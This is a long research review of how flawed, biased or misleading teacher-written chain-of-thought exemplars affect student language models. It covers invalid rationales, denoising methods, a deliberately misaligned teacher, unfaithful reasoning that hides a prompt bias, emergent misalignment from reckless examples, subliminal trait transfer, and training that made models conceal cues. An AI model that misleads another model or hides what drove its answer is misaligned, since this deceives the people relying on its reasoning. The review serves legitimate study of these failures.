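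The next table shows percent accuracy on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. PaLM and Flan-PaLM are Google models.

| Student | No rationales | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 |

Given invalid exemplars, text-davinci-002 didn't copy their reasoning. When it got the right answer, its own steps were almost always sound. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already reason about such problems and that the exemplars mainly showed it what form to use. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) cites their work for the finding that invalid exemplars have little effect.

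Invalid reasoning in the examples did noticeable harm to text-davinci-002. Wang and colleagues say the model kept over 80% of its performance with invalid rationales, but that figure includes what it could do without any rationales. Valid rationales added 33 points and invalid ones added 24, so invalid reasoning lost over a quarter of the benefit. Of the 800 test questions, the model answered 134 correctly only with valid reasoning in the prompt and 62 correctly only with invalid reasoning, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

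Other faults did much more harm than invalid logic. With the steps in the wrong order, text-davinci-002 scored 23.1%. When the exemplar question about chocolates came with a solution about the length of somebody's hair, with different numbers and a different answer, it scored 11.0%, lower than with no rationales. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its solutions in that condition and found that in 15 the student had copied the mismatch, writing about something other than the question.

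### When correctness matters

Zhao et al. and Zhou et al. both used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. False content made almost no difference in one experiment and lowered accuracy by 40 points in the other. Since the student model was the same, the disagreement must come from the tasks and the kinds of fault.

One possible explanation is that the content of a rationale matters when it gives the student a rule it lacks, and matters less when the exemplars mainly set the format and style of the answer. This is an inference from comparing the experiments, none of which tested it directly, although Wang and colleagues come close when they attribute the robustness of stronger models to prior knowledge. Several results fit:

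- GPT-3.5 could barely add in base 9 without exemplars, so it depended on them for the method, and false steps ruined its performance.
- It already got about half of the medical questions right with exemplars that had no rationales. An explanation of how to treat one disease rarely contains a fact needed for the next question, so a wrong one takes little away.
- The cost of invalid arithmetic shrank from 9 points for text-davinci-002 to 3 for the stronger text-davinci-003. It disappeared for Flan-PaLM, whose training had included step-by-step arithmetic.
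- When Zhou and colleagues shuffled clean rationales among the base-9 exemplars, accuracy fell only to 34.5%. A rationale for the wrong sum still shows how to carry in base 9.

The results on family relationships fit less well. GPT-3.5 scored 40.0% without exemplars, and clean exemplars added less than 6 points, so it can't have learned much from them. Yet exemplars with many false steps lowered its score to 28.3%, so false content can evidently do harm even where correct content helps little. Perhaps the student copies the pattern of adding a remark about relatives after each step, and its own remarks then mislead it.

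Some of the dataset's answers also differ from ordinary usage. For example, the official answer for a son's father's brother is "brother", but most people would say "brother-in-law", as GPT-3.5 did when it worked through this example by itself. The exemplars may therefore have taught the student some of the dataset's conventions.

Commands are a problem for the explanation in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5 scored only 8.8% on them without exemplars, so it needed the rules. But false rules, such as one that translates "left" as a right turn, did no more harm than true remarks about traffic. The same exemplars also include the correct translations and repeat them in their answers, which may outweigh the false ones. In base 9, by contrast, the false steps support what the student would do by default.

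How the errors were added may also matter. Wang and colleagues replaced valid steps with invalid ones that still read smoothly, while NoRa's extra steps interrupt the reasoning. Interruption can't be the whole reason for the harm, since irrelevant steps interrupt just as much, yet base-9 accuracy was 20 points higher with them than with false steps. A cleaner test would use exemplars for ordinary base-10 addition and insert either the same stray sums, which would be true there, or other sums that a student could recognise as false. If the explanation is right, neither should do much harm to a student that can already add.

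### Evidence from newer models

Later experiments mostly change something else about the test. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) is the closest to a direct follow-up, and it varied the number of exemplars. With four or five, false rationales with correct answers made almost no difference to accuracy. With 40 noisy exemplars, accuracy fell by nearly half. The paper's explanation is that what the model learned in training dominates at first, but a large number of bad exemplars can override it. If so, false rationales that look harmless in a test with a few exemplars could still reduce accuracy in a longer prompt.

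Cheng and colleagues found that exemplars mainly show newer models how to format their answers to maths problems. This fits the idea that an example's content matters little when the student already knows the method. It doesn't show how false steps would affect the same models on a task they can't yet do.

Reasoning models are fairly good at recovering from errors in their own work. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted models partway through a solution and altered the reasoning so far. The models usually recovered, and larger ones did so more reliably, though early changes did more harm than late ones. Rewording the reasoning to remove expressions of doubt lowered performance, which suggests that these expressions are important to recovery.

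A model may find it harder to recover from an error in an exemplar than from one in its own draft. It can check its draft against the question, but the prompt presents the exemplar as a correct solution to a different problem. *Lost in the Noise* also found that irrelevant material in the prompt still misleads reasoning models, and that neither better prompting nor ordinary fine-tuning made them meaningfully more robust.

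Training on worked solutions gives results similar to Wang and colleagues'. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) altered 4,618 correct solutions before training a student on them. Deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps lowered accuracy far more than changing the content within steps. With enough inserted steps, the student did no better than before training, and sometimes worse, even though it wrote longer answers with more words typical of reasoning. A solution whose individual steps look fine can therefore be a bad training example if the steps don't follow from one another.

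### Rewriting noisy rationales with one clean example

Zhou and colleagues also propose a repair method, called contrastive denoising with noisy chain-of-thought, or CD-CoT. It needs one exemplar with a rationale known to be clean. In their experiments, the student did all the work itself:

1. The student gets the clean exemplar and one noisy exemplar. The prompt says that both answers are correct but that the second explanation is "distracted", and asks for a correct explanation that is consistent with the first. The student does this five times for each noisy exemplar.
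2. The method discards rewritten versions that no longer reach the known answer and picks two of the rest at random.
3. It builds two prompts, each with one rewritten version of every noisy exemplar, the clean exemplar and the new question. The student answers one prompt twice and the other three times.
4. The most common of the five answers is the final one.

This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 17.8 points across the five tasks and all noise levels. The gain was largest in base 9 with false steps, where average accuracy rose from 13.1% to 53.7%.

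That comparison overstates the benefit of rewriting, because CD-CoT also adds a clean exemplar to the prompt and takes a vote. Zhou and colleagues separated these effects in base 9. Every prompt in the next table includes the clean exemplar.

| Exemplars | One answer | Vote | Rewriting, one answer | Rewriting and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with many irrelevant steps, one clean | 36.2 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 58.3 |
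| Three with many false steps, one clean | 16.1 | 24.3 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Four clean | 50.8 | 67.3 | – | – |

With many false steps, accuracy was 6.0% before any repair. The clean exemplar added about 10 points, rewriting added another 21, and voting added 10 more. Voting therefore helps again once the prompt no longer pushes every attempt towards the same mistake. With irrelevant steps, the three parts contributed about equally.

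How the clean exemplar is used also matters. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* proposes showing a model valid and invalid reasoning side by side so that it learns from the contrast. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with the same clean exemplar and many false steps, accuracy was 30.7%, compared with 37.0% for rewriting without a vote. Telling the student where the first bad step was, so that it could correct the rationale from there, gave only 14.1%. The student apparently imitates a good rationale more easily than it repairs a bad one, even when it is told where the error is.

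Like other filters, CD-CoT could pass a rationale that contains a false step, since its second stage checks only the final answer. The method works because the rewriting removes most of the false steps before the check. In one printed case, it deleted both stray sums from a base-9 rationale and left the rest almost unchanged. A method that rewrote the rationale without a clean example also removed the sums, but it changed the style of the explanation.

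Four clean exemplars were still better than one clean and three repaired ones. Someone who can write one good rationale can often write three more, which is probably the better choice for a fixed prompt with four exemplars. CD-CoT makes more sense for a large pool of rationales that nobody has time to read. It used about 5,600 tokens per question at the middle level of false steps, compared with about 830 for a plain prompt. Zhou and colleagues drew new exemplars for each question, so the rewriting had to be repeated each time. With fixed exemplars, CD-CoT would rewrite them only once, and each question would then take about 2,200 tokens.

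The method also depends on the student's ability. At the middle level of false steps, it raised Gemini-Pro's base-9 accuracy from 21.2% to 76.7%, but Llama2-70B stayed at 2.7%. Mixtral's accuracy, which was slightly below GPT-3.5's with clean exemplars, fell from 16.3% to 8.7% when CD-CoT tried to remove irrelevant steps. A student too weak to follow a rationale is unlikely to rewrite one well. Zhou and colleagues didn't test rewriting by a stronger model, but in-context teaching already has one in the teacher, which would need to rewrite each exemplar only once.

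## Teachers that are biased or that mislead

The false steps in NoRa differ from one exemplar to the next, but a biased teacher may repeat the same fault in every rationale, and the student can then learn it as part of the task. This can happen even when every statement is true. For example, if the right answer happens to be option (A) in every exemplar, each exemplar is correct on its own, and the pattern is visible only across the whole set.

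### A teacher that explains the test question

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, studied helpful teachers and a deliberately misleading one. In most of their experiments, the teacher explains the very question the student has to answer. The student's prompt also contains four to eight exemplars with human explanations. For a new question x, the teacher writes the rationale and the student adds only the answer:

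r ~ T(r | x)

y ~ S(y | exemplars, x, r)

Zhao and colleagues' definition of in-context teaching excludes such set-ups, and most of these results don't show how well reused exemplars would work.

The explanations were supposed to help without giving away the answer. The teacher gave only the first step of its solution on GSM8K and relevant facts on the other two tasks. But an explanation meant to help can come close to giving the answer away. One human explanation printed in the paper, for a CommonsenseQA question, supports the right option and then dismisses the other four.

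The table shows the student's percent accuracy when it answered alone, when a larger model explained every question, and when people explained every question. The models come from two families, Google's Flan-T5 and Meta's LLaMA.

| Task | Student | Teacher | Alone | Teacher's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 58.5 | 63.0 | 82.0 |
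| StrategyQA | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | 61.1 | 69.4 | 81.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 84.8 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| GSM8K | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | 9.6 | 12.3 | 21.1 |

Every student improved by 3 to 8 points, but human explanations helped at least twice as much. Explanations from weaker teachers lowered accuracy. LLaMA-65B fell from 77.6% to 69.1% on StrategyQA when it used LLaMA-7B's explanations. A weak teacher's explanations did work well for GPT-3.5 in the medical experiments, but that teacher had the correct answers and was explaining different questions from the ones GPT-3.5 had to answer.

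Saha and colleagues also tried tailoring the explanations to the student. They showed the teacher a few human explanations that had turned the student's wrong answers into right ones, and asked for more like these. When the teacher explained a fifth of the questions, tailoring raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to 69.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). When it explained all the questions, tailoring made no difference.

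The tailored explanations tended to be shorter and more direct. One question was whether the actress Brooke Shields could succeed at the University of Pennsylvania. The student answered no when given the ordinary explanation, that she is an actress and the university belongs to the Ivy League. It answered yes when given the tailored one, that she attended Princeton. The tailored explanation contained a more useful fact, so its benefit in this case didn't come only from a style that suited the student.

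One experiment did reuse exemplars. LLaMA-65B explained ten questions, two at a time, and LLaMA-7B then answered new StrategyQA questions with no further help. With all ten explained questions in its prompt, LLaMA-7B scored 61.6%, compared with 57.9% when the same kind of exemplars had no explanations and 53.9% when it had explained them itself. Unlike the medical results, these scores seem to favor a stronger teacher, but the comparison with self-explanation is confounded because the self-explained exemplars also contained the student's own answers. A student that gets four in ten questions wrong will have put several wrong answers into its prompt.

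### What the misleading teacher did

Saha and colleagues conclude that a misaligned teacher, one that works against the student, can lower the student's accuracy to random chance. They ran two tests, and the large drop occurred in the one where the teacher did not deliberately give false information.

In that test, the teacher chose which questions to explain. It first estimated how much each explanation would help:

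U = c(with explanation) − c(without explanation)

Here c is the teacher's estimate of the probability that the student assigns to the right answer. A helpful teacher explains the questions with the highest U. The misaligned teacher started with the lowest, which the student would probably answer correctly alone but incorrectly after reading the explanation. With 60% of the questions explained in this order, Flan-T5-Large's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 50.8%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing on these yes-or-no questions. The teacher wrote its explanations in the normal way, and the harm came from choosing questions where its unintentional mistakes were most likely to mislead the student. Once it explained every question, the order no longer mattered and accuracy was back above 62%.

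In the other test, the researchers prompted the teacher to write misleading explanations by giving it examples with wrong answers and subtly altered facts. In an example about whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the altered explanation says that strawberries grow high up on a tree. The teacher then wrote new explanations in the same manner. The student scored 0.2 to 3.2 points lower with these than with honest explanations, but still 4 to 11 points higher than with no explanations.

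The student did surprisingly well with a misleading teacher, probably for two reasons. The teacher was a small model that may have imitated the false examples poorly, so that many of its explanations were still true. It also still chose the questions where its explanations were predicted to help most. A strong model that wrote convincing false explanations and chose questions where they would do harm could be far more damaging, but nobody tested that combination.

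Neither attack applies directly to reused exemplars. A teacher that writes exemplars in advance has no access to the later questions, so it can't pick out the ones the student would otherwise get right or invent a false fact for each. A false statement about strawberries, for example, will rarely affect a question about owls. A flaw in an exemplar does lasting harm only if the student can apply it to new questions, as it can with a wrong rule for carrying in base 9 or a pattern in the answers.

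### Exemplars whose answer is always (A)

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the options in multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always (A). Given a new question, the models leaned towards (A) and wrote step-by-step reasoning to justify it, without mentioning that every earlier answer had been (A).

A filter that examines one exemplar at a time can't catch this fault, because each exemplar's question, reasoning and answer are correct. The problem appears only when the exemplars are taken together. The pattern can affect any multiple-choice question, since each has an option (A).

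Not every model falls for it. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, a follow-up with Turpin as a co-author, found that the (A) pattern barely affected the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Other patterns affected it strongly. In one test, they put a black square beside the right option in every exemplar, then put the square beside a wrong option in the new question. They measured the difference

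P(marked wrong answer | exemplars with squares) − P(same wrong answer | neutral prompt)

The squares raised the share of these wrong answers by 52 points, from 12.5% to 64.2%. Accuracy was 28.2%, compared with 61.7% for the neutral prompt.

A black square is an artificial clue, and the experimenters had to add it to the new question as well. Another of their tests is closer to something that could happen by accident. GPT-3.5 had to judge whether a bet had been worth taking, given the odds and the outcome. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $100 is a bad one, even if the person wins, because it loses $35 on average. In the biased exemplars, all the good bets won and all the bad bets lost, so GPT-3.5 could get them right from the outcome alone. On new questions where a good bet lost or a bad bet won, it gave the wrong answer 47.6% of the time. When half of the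 exemplars were counterexamples of this kind, the error rate was 13.2%.

The exemplars in both tests contained answers but no rationales. A rationale that worked out the average winnings might have protected the student by showing it the right method. But if the teacher had been misled by the same coincidence, its rationale could have argued from the outcome and made things worse. Chua and colleagues didn't test either case.

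### How fluent reasoning hides an inherited bias

A student's written reasoning is a poor place to look for signs of a bias it has picked up from its exemplars. Chua and colleagues read 55 explanations in which GPT-3.5 had followed the squares, and none mentioned them. They also read 15 explanations from the betting task, and none mentioned the pattern there.

The reasoning often looks sound, too. The researchers read 363 of GPT-3.5's responses to several kinds of misleading prompts, all on difficult exam questions. The model gave the biased answer with a consistent argument for it in 27.2% of them, and with obvious flaws in its logic in another 24.1%. So a careful reader who didn't know the answer would have caught fewer than half of the biased responses.

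In an exam question about what is likely to increase economic growth, the right answer is tax credits for investment, but the prompt biased GPT-3.5 towards "a falling stock of capital goods". The model wrote that such a fall can mean businesses are investing in newer, more efficient technology. In another case, about oil spills, the model wrote from a neutral prompt that oil reduces the nutrients available to plants, and from a biased prompt that oil breaks down and increases them. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so a reader can tell that the prompt determined the answer only by comparing the two.

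This is possible because many questions have some true or half-true claims that support a wrong option. A pattern can lead the student to an answer, and the student can then select claims that support it, which makes its reasoning unfaithful in the sense used in the first section. Checking each claim may reveal no problem, because the bias lies in which claims the student selected and how much weight it gave them.

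Reasoning models acknowledge the squares somewhat more often, but still leave them out in most cases. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test with squares and looked at the cases where a model had switched to the marked answer. The reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google acknowledged the squares in 17%, 25% and 35% of these cases, compared with 3% for the best ordinary model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are now old. When the prompt instead said that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, the same three reasoning models acknowledged this 47% to 68% of the time. A pattern spread over several exemplars is apparently harder for a model to report than an opinion stated outright.

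A student can also learn to ignore misleading cues, but this requires changing its weights. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to give the same reasoning with and without a misleading cue. After training on one type of cue, it was on average 37% less susceptible to eight others. But Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, applied this training to Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and found that when a cue still changed the answer, the trained models mentioned it less often. This is probably because they had learned to imitate answers to clean prompts, which don't mention a cue. Imran and colleagues' alternative method bases its reward only on how often the model follows the cue, leaving its wording free, and mostly avoided the problem.

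### Harmful advice as an example to follow

The biases described so far affected questions of the same kind, but a set of narrow examples can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Researchers first observed this effect, called emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that examples in the prompt can also cause it.

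Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, asked which feature of the prompt is responsible. They wrote prompts containing eight pieces of reckless advice on one subject, either personal finance or extreme sports. In one condition, the advice appeared as exemplars, each with a question and an answer, and in another, as excerpts from documents to consult. They then asked the model 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects.

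A Gemini 3.1 model gave seriously misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often after the exemplars than after the documents, after which the rate stayed below 1%. The gap was about as large on 35 questions with no connection to money, health or danger. The harmful content was necessary, since harmless advice of the same length and style had no such effect. But it had this effect only when the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue, and not, for instance, when the question-and-answer pairs were labelled as bad examples.

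The result matters here because in-context teaching presents a teacher's text in this way. A system message telling Gemini to treat the block of advice as untrusted evidence reduced the rate to zero, but a student that treated its exemplars that way would probably learn little from them. Using only a few examples doesn't protect the student either. With the financial advice, the gap was largest at two to eight examples, the usual number in a few-shot prompt, and shrank in longer prompts because Gemini refused more often.

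The effect depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect in Grok 4.1 and none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. The examples were also openly reckless, so anyone who read them would have rejected them. The risk is greater for large pools of examples that a program collects and nobody reads.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher's bias might also reach the student through text that contains no sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They reported that a student that started as a copy of the original model also preferred owls after fine-tuning on these numbers.

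The effect is less robust than this suggests. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which followed a similar procedure, a simple preference passed to the student in only one of four models, and a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans, did not pass at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It also reports that the trait tends to fade or vanish if the student's standing instructions differ between training and testing.

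Some later work uses text that resembles a rationale more than lists of numbers do. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher told to love a certain animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and a filter removed paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning. Training on the rest raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1. Accurate text can therefore still pass on its writer's traits, at least when used as training data.

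In-context teaching, however, doesn't change the student's weights. When Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's data in the student's prompt instead of training on it, the trait did not pass on. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, and that two copies of one model are similar enough for this to transfer other traits too.

The effect also usually disappears when the two models are different. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters and found that another copy of the same model picked up some of the skill when trained on the first copy's answers to unrelated instructions. A Nemotron model trained on answers from the letter-counting Qwen model scored 9.5% at letter counting, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. In-context teaching normally pairs two different models, so it has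 both safeguards.

*Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes one exception to the second safeguard. Gemma 3 12B answered open-ended questions with a bias in favour of a subject such as New York City or Ronald Reagan. Even after strict filtering to remove any reference to the subject, training on the answers gave Qwen and OLMo models the same bias. The teacher's bias probably affected the themes and tone of its answers in ways that other models can also pick up. If so, this kind of bias might carry over through a prompt more easily than one hidden in numbers, but the experiment tested only training.

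### Three claims about inherited bias

The worry that a strong model's explanations will pass its biases to a weaker model combines three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The best-supported claim is that a bias in exemplars can affect the student. The squares, the bets and the reckless advice each changed behaviour by 30 points or more in at least one model. But GPT-3.5 largely ignored the (A) pattern and the reversed yes-or-no answers in Zhao and colleagues' exemplars. Nobody has a good explanation of which patterns a given student will pick up.

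That real teachers' rationales contain such biases is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. In all the experiments above, researchers planted the bias or told the teacher to have it. The most relevant evidence about unprompted bias concerns questions, not rationales. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write multiple-choice questions, and all ten placed the right answers unevenly. Llama models favoured (A), Qwen and DeepSeek models favoured (B), and Gemini models favoured (B) and (C). Almost all of them neglected (D). To measure the imbalance, Tang and colleagues added up how far each option's share was from a quarter:

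|p(A) − ¼| + |p(B) − ¼| + |p(C) − ¼| + |p(D) − ¼|

Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.66 on questions about school subjects. Half of that sum, about a third, is the share of its answers that would have to move to make the positions even. A teacher that invents its own example questions could therefore unintentionally create a milder version of Turpin and colleagues' pattern. If the questions come from an existing dataset, so do the answer positions, and the teacher adds no such bias.

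Rationales can share a pattern, such as the "X, so Y" form of many human explanations in e-SNLI. A teacher's prompt can also bias its rationales, as GPT-3.5's arguments for biased answers illustrate. But we lack a count of how often an ordinary teacher with ordinary instructions repeats a misleading argument across a set of exemplars.

The third claim is that students inherit such biases at some measured rate. For in-context teaching, that rate would be

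P(biased answer | biased teacher's exemplars) − P(biased answer | neutral teacher's exemplars)

with the same questions and answers in both prompts. None of these experiments measured it for rationales by a real teacher with a bias of its own. The 19.1 points for dolphins come closest to a rate of inheritance, but they depend on fine-tuning. The 52 points for the squares come from a prompt, but no teacher wrote those exemplars.

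Some studies have tracked how biases pass between models through prompts, though without exemplars. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) had four models decide one after another, each reading the earlier reasoning, in situations such as choosing between candidates of different ages. An early preference grew along the chain because later models treated the first one's reasoning as confirmation. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites another study from the same year in which hidden cues in prompts spread biases between agents. In a chain, however, every model discusses the same decision, as in Saha and colleagues' main set-up. To pass on a bias, an exemplar about one decision would have to influence a different decision.

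The missing experiment would require fairly few resources. Two versions of a teacher, one with a known bias, would explain the same example questions. The usual filters would remove bad rationales, and the student would then answer questions where the bias favors a wrong answer.

### Checking a set of exemplars for shared faults

The simplest check is to count how often the right answer falls in each position. Random order isn't enough for a small set. With five exemplars and four options, three or more of the right answers will share a position about 41% of the time. Assigning the positions deliberately is safer, for instance by using eight exemplars and putting the right answer in each position twice. The same applies to yes-or-no answers and to labels such as entailment and contradiction, which can be balanced in the same way. If the options are reordered after the teacher has written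 its rationales, any option letters in the rationales have to change too.

A short program balances the positions more reliably than the teacher does when asked. When Tang and colleagues told their models to balance them, the larger models and those trained to reason mostly succeeded, but small ones still had trouble. However, counting misses any pattern that nobody thought to check for.

Using several teachers can help with the rest. If one teacher has a habit that the others don't share, it will appear in only some of the exemplars, and the student is less likely to treat it as part of the task. One can also run the student separately with each teacher's exemplars and read the questions on which its answers differ. But teachers often have the same biases, such as neglecting option (D). In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, a chain that mixed two types of model still amplified bias, more than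 one of the unmixed chains and less than the other, so mixing seems to average biases more than it cancels them.

Counterexamples are the most direct test of a suspected pattern, and they can also help correct it. In the betting task, exemplars in which half the outcomes contradicted the odds kept the error rate at 13.2% instead of 47.6%. A test needs questions on which the suspected pattern gives a wrong answer, such as good bets that lost. To test for a bias towards one answer position, it is enough to ask each question several times with the right answer in a different place. If accuracy is much higher when the right answer is (A), the student is biased towards (A). A second run with balanced exemplars, or none, will show whether the exemplars caused the bias.

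Smaller biases take more questions to detect. A 50-point effect like that of the squares is obvious with 50 questions. Reliably detecting a rise in biased answers from 12.5% to 17.5% takes roughly 800 questions for each set of exemplars, or fewer if both sets are tested on the same questions and the student's answers are fairly stable. Most tests people use to choose exemplars are far smaller, and few include questions on which a shortcut would fail.

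## DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions given to reasoning models

Reasoning models already write long solutions on their own, so they may have little to learn from someone else's. Cheng and colleagues found that newer models often solve maths problems best without exemplars. But their exemplars were short solutions of the kind people wrote for older models, and a better teacher might have made a difference. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and accuracy still fell. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who tested invalid arithmetic.)

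### More solutions, lower accuracy

The exemplars came from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of mathematics, science, programming and puzzle questions with R1's reasoning and answers. For each test question, a search program found the most similar questions in the collection and put them in the prompt with R1's solutions. The students were three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions.

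| Test | Loss with one exemplar | Loss with three |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | roughly 6–16% | up to 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1–5% | 4–8% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school pupils, and the 2025 edition has only 30 problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

Wang and colleagues give the losses as percentages without saying whether they mean percentage points or shares of the original score. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 42.0% on AIME without exemplars, so a 35% loss would leave it at 7% if measured in percentage points, or about 27% if measured as a share of its score.

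Each score is an average of five runs, or 150 attempts on AIME. Random variation could still shift such an average by up to about 4 points, so one model's 6-point loss might be chance. But chance is much less likely to explain why all five models lost accuracy on both tests, and lost more as the number of exemplars grew.

The result also counts against the idea that a student learns best from a familiar style. The two students trained on R1's solutions should have found R1's exemplars at least as familiar as any others, but they also did worse with them. Wang and colleagues point out that if in-context learning works like a brief period of extra training, as some theorists hold, these exemplars should have acted like more of the training the students had already had.

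Part of the loss may have a simpler cause, which is that the exemplars left the student too few tokens to finish its solution. On AIME, R1's reasoning averaged about 6,100 tokens per exemplar, and its final answer added 750. Three exemplars therefore took up over 20,000 tokens, and the experiments used a limit of about 32,000. If this limit covered both the prompt and the student's solution, as such limits usually do, the student had about 11,000 tokens left. That is often too few, since small Qwen3 models wrote roughly 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on AIME problems in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026).

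On GPQA the exemplars were about half as long and the losses were smaller, which fits this explanation. The explanation works less well for a single exemplar, which would leave around 25,000 tokens for the solution. Wang and colleagues don't report how many solutions ran out of tokens.

### Copying the wrong thing

Wang and colleagues read the students' solutions and describe two kinds of failure. In the first, which they call semantic misleading, the student treats a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copies steps from it.

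Their main example is an AIME problem about counting the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The exemplar used the same digits to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and part of its solution was to split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The student adopted this idea and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must both add up to 18. Wang and colleagues object that the student ignored the actual conditions for divisibility by 22, which are that the last digit is even and the two sums differ by a multiple of 11.

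However, the student's conclusion is correct. Four different digits from 1 to 8 add up to at least 10 and at most 26, so the two sums can differ by at most 16. The difference must be 0 or 11. All eight digits add up to 36, an even number, so the difference can't be 11, and both sums have to be 18. The student overlooked the even last digit and may have arrived at 18 for a bad reason, but the example is weaker evidence of harmful copying than Wang and colleagues suggest.

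In the second type of failure, the student does not transfer a method that would have helped. In another AIME problem, eight people choose from 16 chairs in a row so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The exemplar had turned a rule about letters into a list of forbidden neighbouring pairs, such as A–B and B–C. Listing neighbouring chairs in the same way would have shown that the new rule forbids three occupied chairs in a row. The student skipped this step and assumed that no two people could sit side by side. Only 9 sets of chairs satisfy that stricter rule, while 2,907 satisfy the real one.

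This could equally be copying, since the exemplar's rule was also about pairs. A physics example separates the two failures better. The exemplar used three steps to calculate how far an unstable particle travels: finding its lifetime at rest, lengthening that for its speed, and calculating the distance. The new question needed the same steps, so copying them would have worked. The student left out the second step and got a distance that was too short.

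These cases make the explanation plausible, but Wang and colleagues don't count how often each failure occurred. They also used only exemplars that resembled the question. It would be easy to test exemplars about unrelated problems, which should do less harm if resemblance misleads the student and about as much if length does.

### Removing the exemplars before the answer

Let z be the student's reasoning and y its answer. With a new question x and a set of exemplars D, the probability of a given reasoning and answer is

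p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) p(y | x, z, D)

This rule of probability holds for any model. D appears twice on the right-hand side, so the exemplars can do harm while the student is reasoning, while it is writing its answer, or both.

To separate these, Wang and colleagues let the student reason with one exemplar in its prompt and stopped it at the marker that ends the reasoning. They then removed the exemplar and had the student answer from the question and its own reasoning:

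p(z | x, D) p(y | x, z)

They tried this on Qwen3-1.7B and on the 7-billion-parameter student trained on R1's solutions. Both models did better than when the exemplar stayed in view throughout, but worse than with no exemplar. Because the exemplar could affect the answer only through the reasoning z, the remaining loss must come from worse reasoning.

### Insight-to-Solve

If R1's full solution distracts the student, a short description of the method might be more useful. Wang and colleagues' Insight-to-Solve (I2S) has the student write this description itself, with one exemplar:

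1. The student compares the exemplar's question with the new one and lists similarities and differences, without solving anything.
2. It reads R1's solution and notes which strategies could help with the new question.
3. It solves the new question using the comparison and these notes. R1's solution is no longer in the prompt, although the exemplar's question is.

In symbols, with xₑ and zₑ for the exemplar's question and reasoning, the three steps are

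c ~ p(c | x, xₑ)

a ~ p(a | c, zₑ)

z ~ p(z | x, a)

A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds of revision. In each round, the student suggests several corrections to its reasoning, picks the best one and rewrites the reasoning accordingly. In *Beyond Examples*, Wu, Feng and colleagues take a similar approach, replacing solved examples with more general patterns of thought.

The best-known result is for GPT-4.1, which rose from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME, or about four more problems out of 30. But GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, and OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* uses it as the example of a non-reasoning one. I2S makes such a model analyse the problem in stages, which alone might raise its score. The reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points on AIME, less than one problem, and 1.7 on GPQA.

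### How much of the gain is extra computation

I2S calls the student three times with the new question in its prompt, so Wang and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over three attempts without exemplars. They compared I2S+ with a vote over 32 attempts, which they consider roughly similar in computation. The table shows percent accuracy. "R1-7B" and "R1-14B" are students that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions.

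| Student and test | One attempt | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, AIME | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
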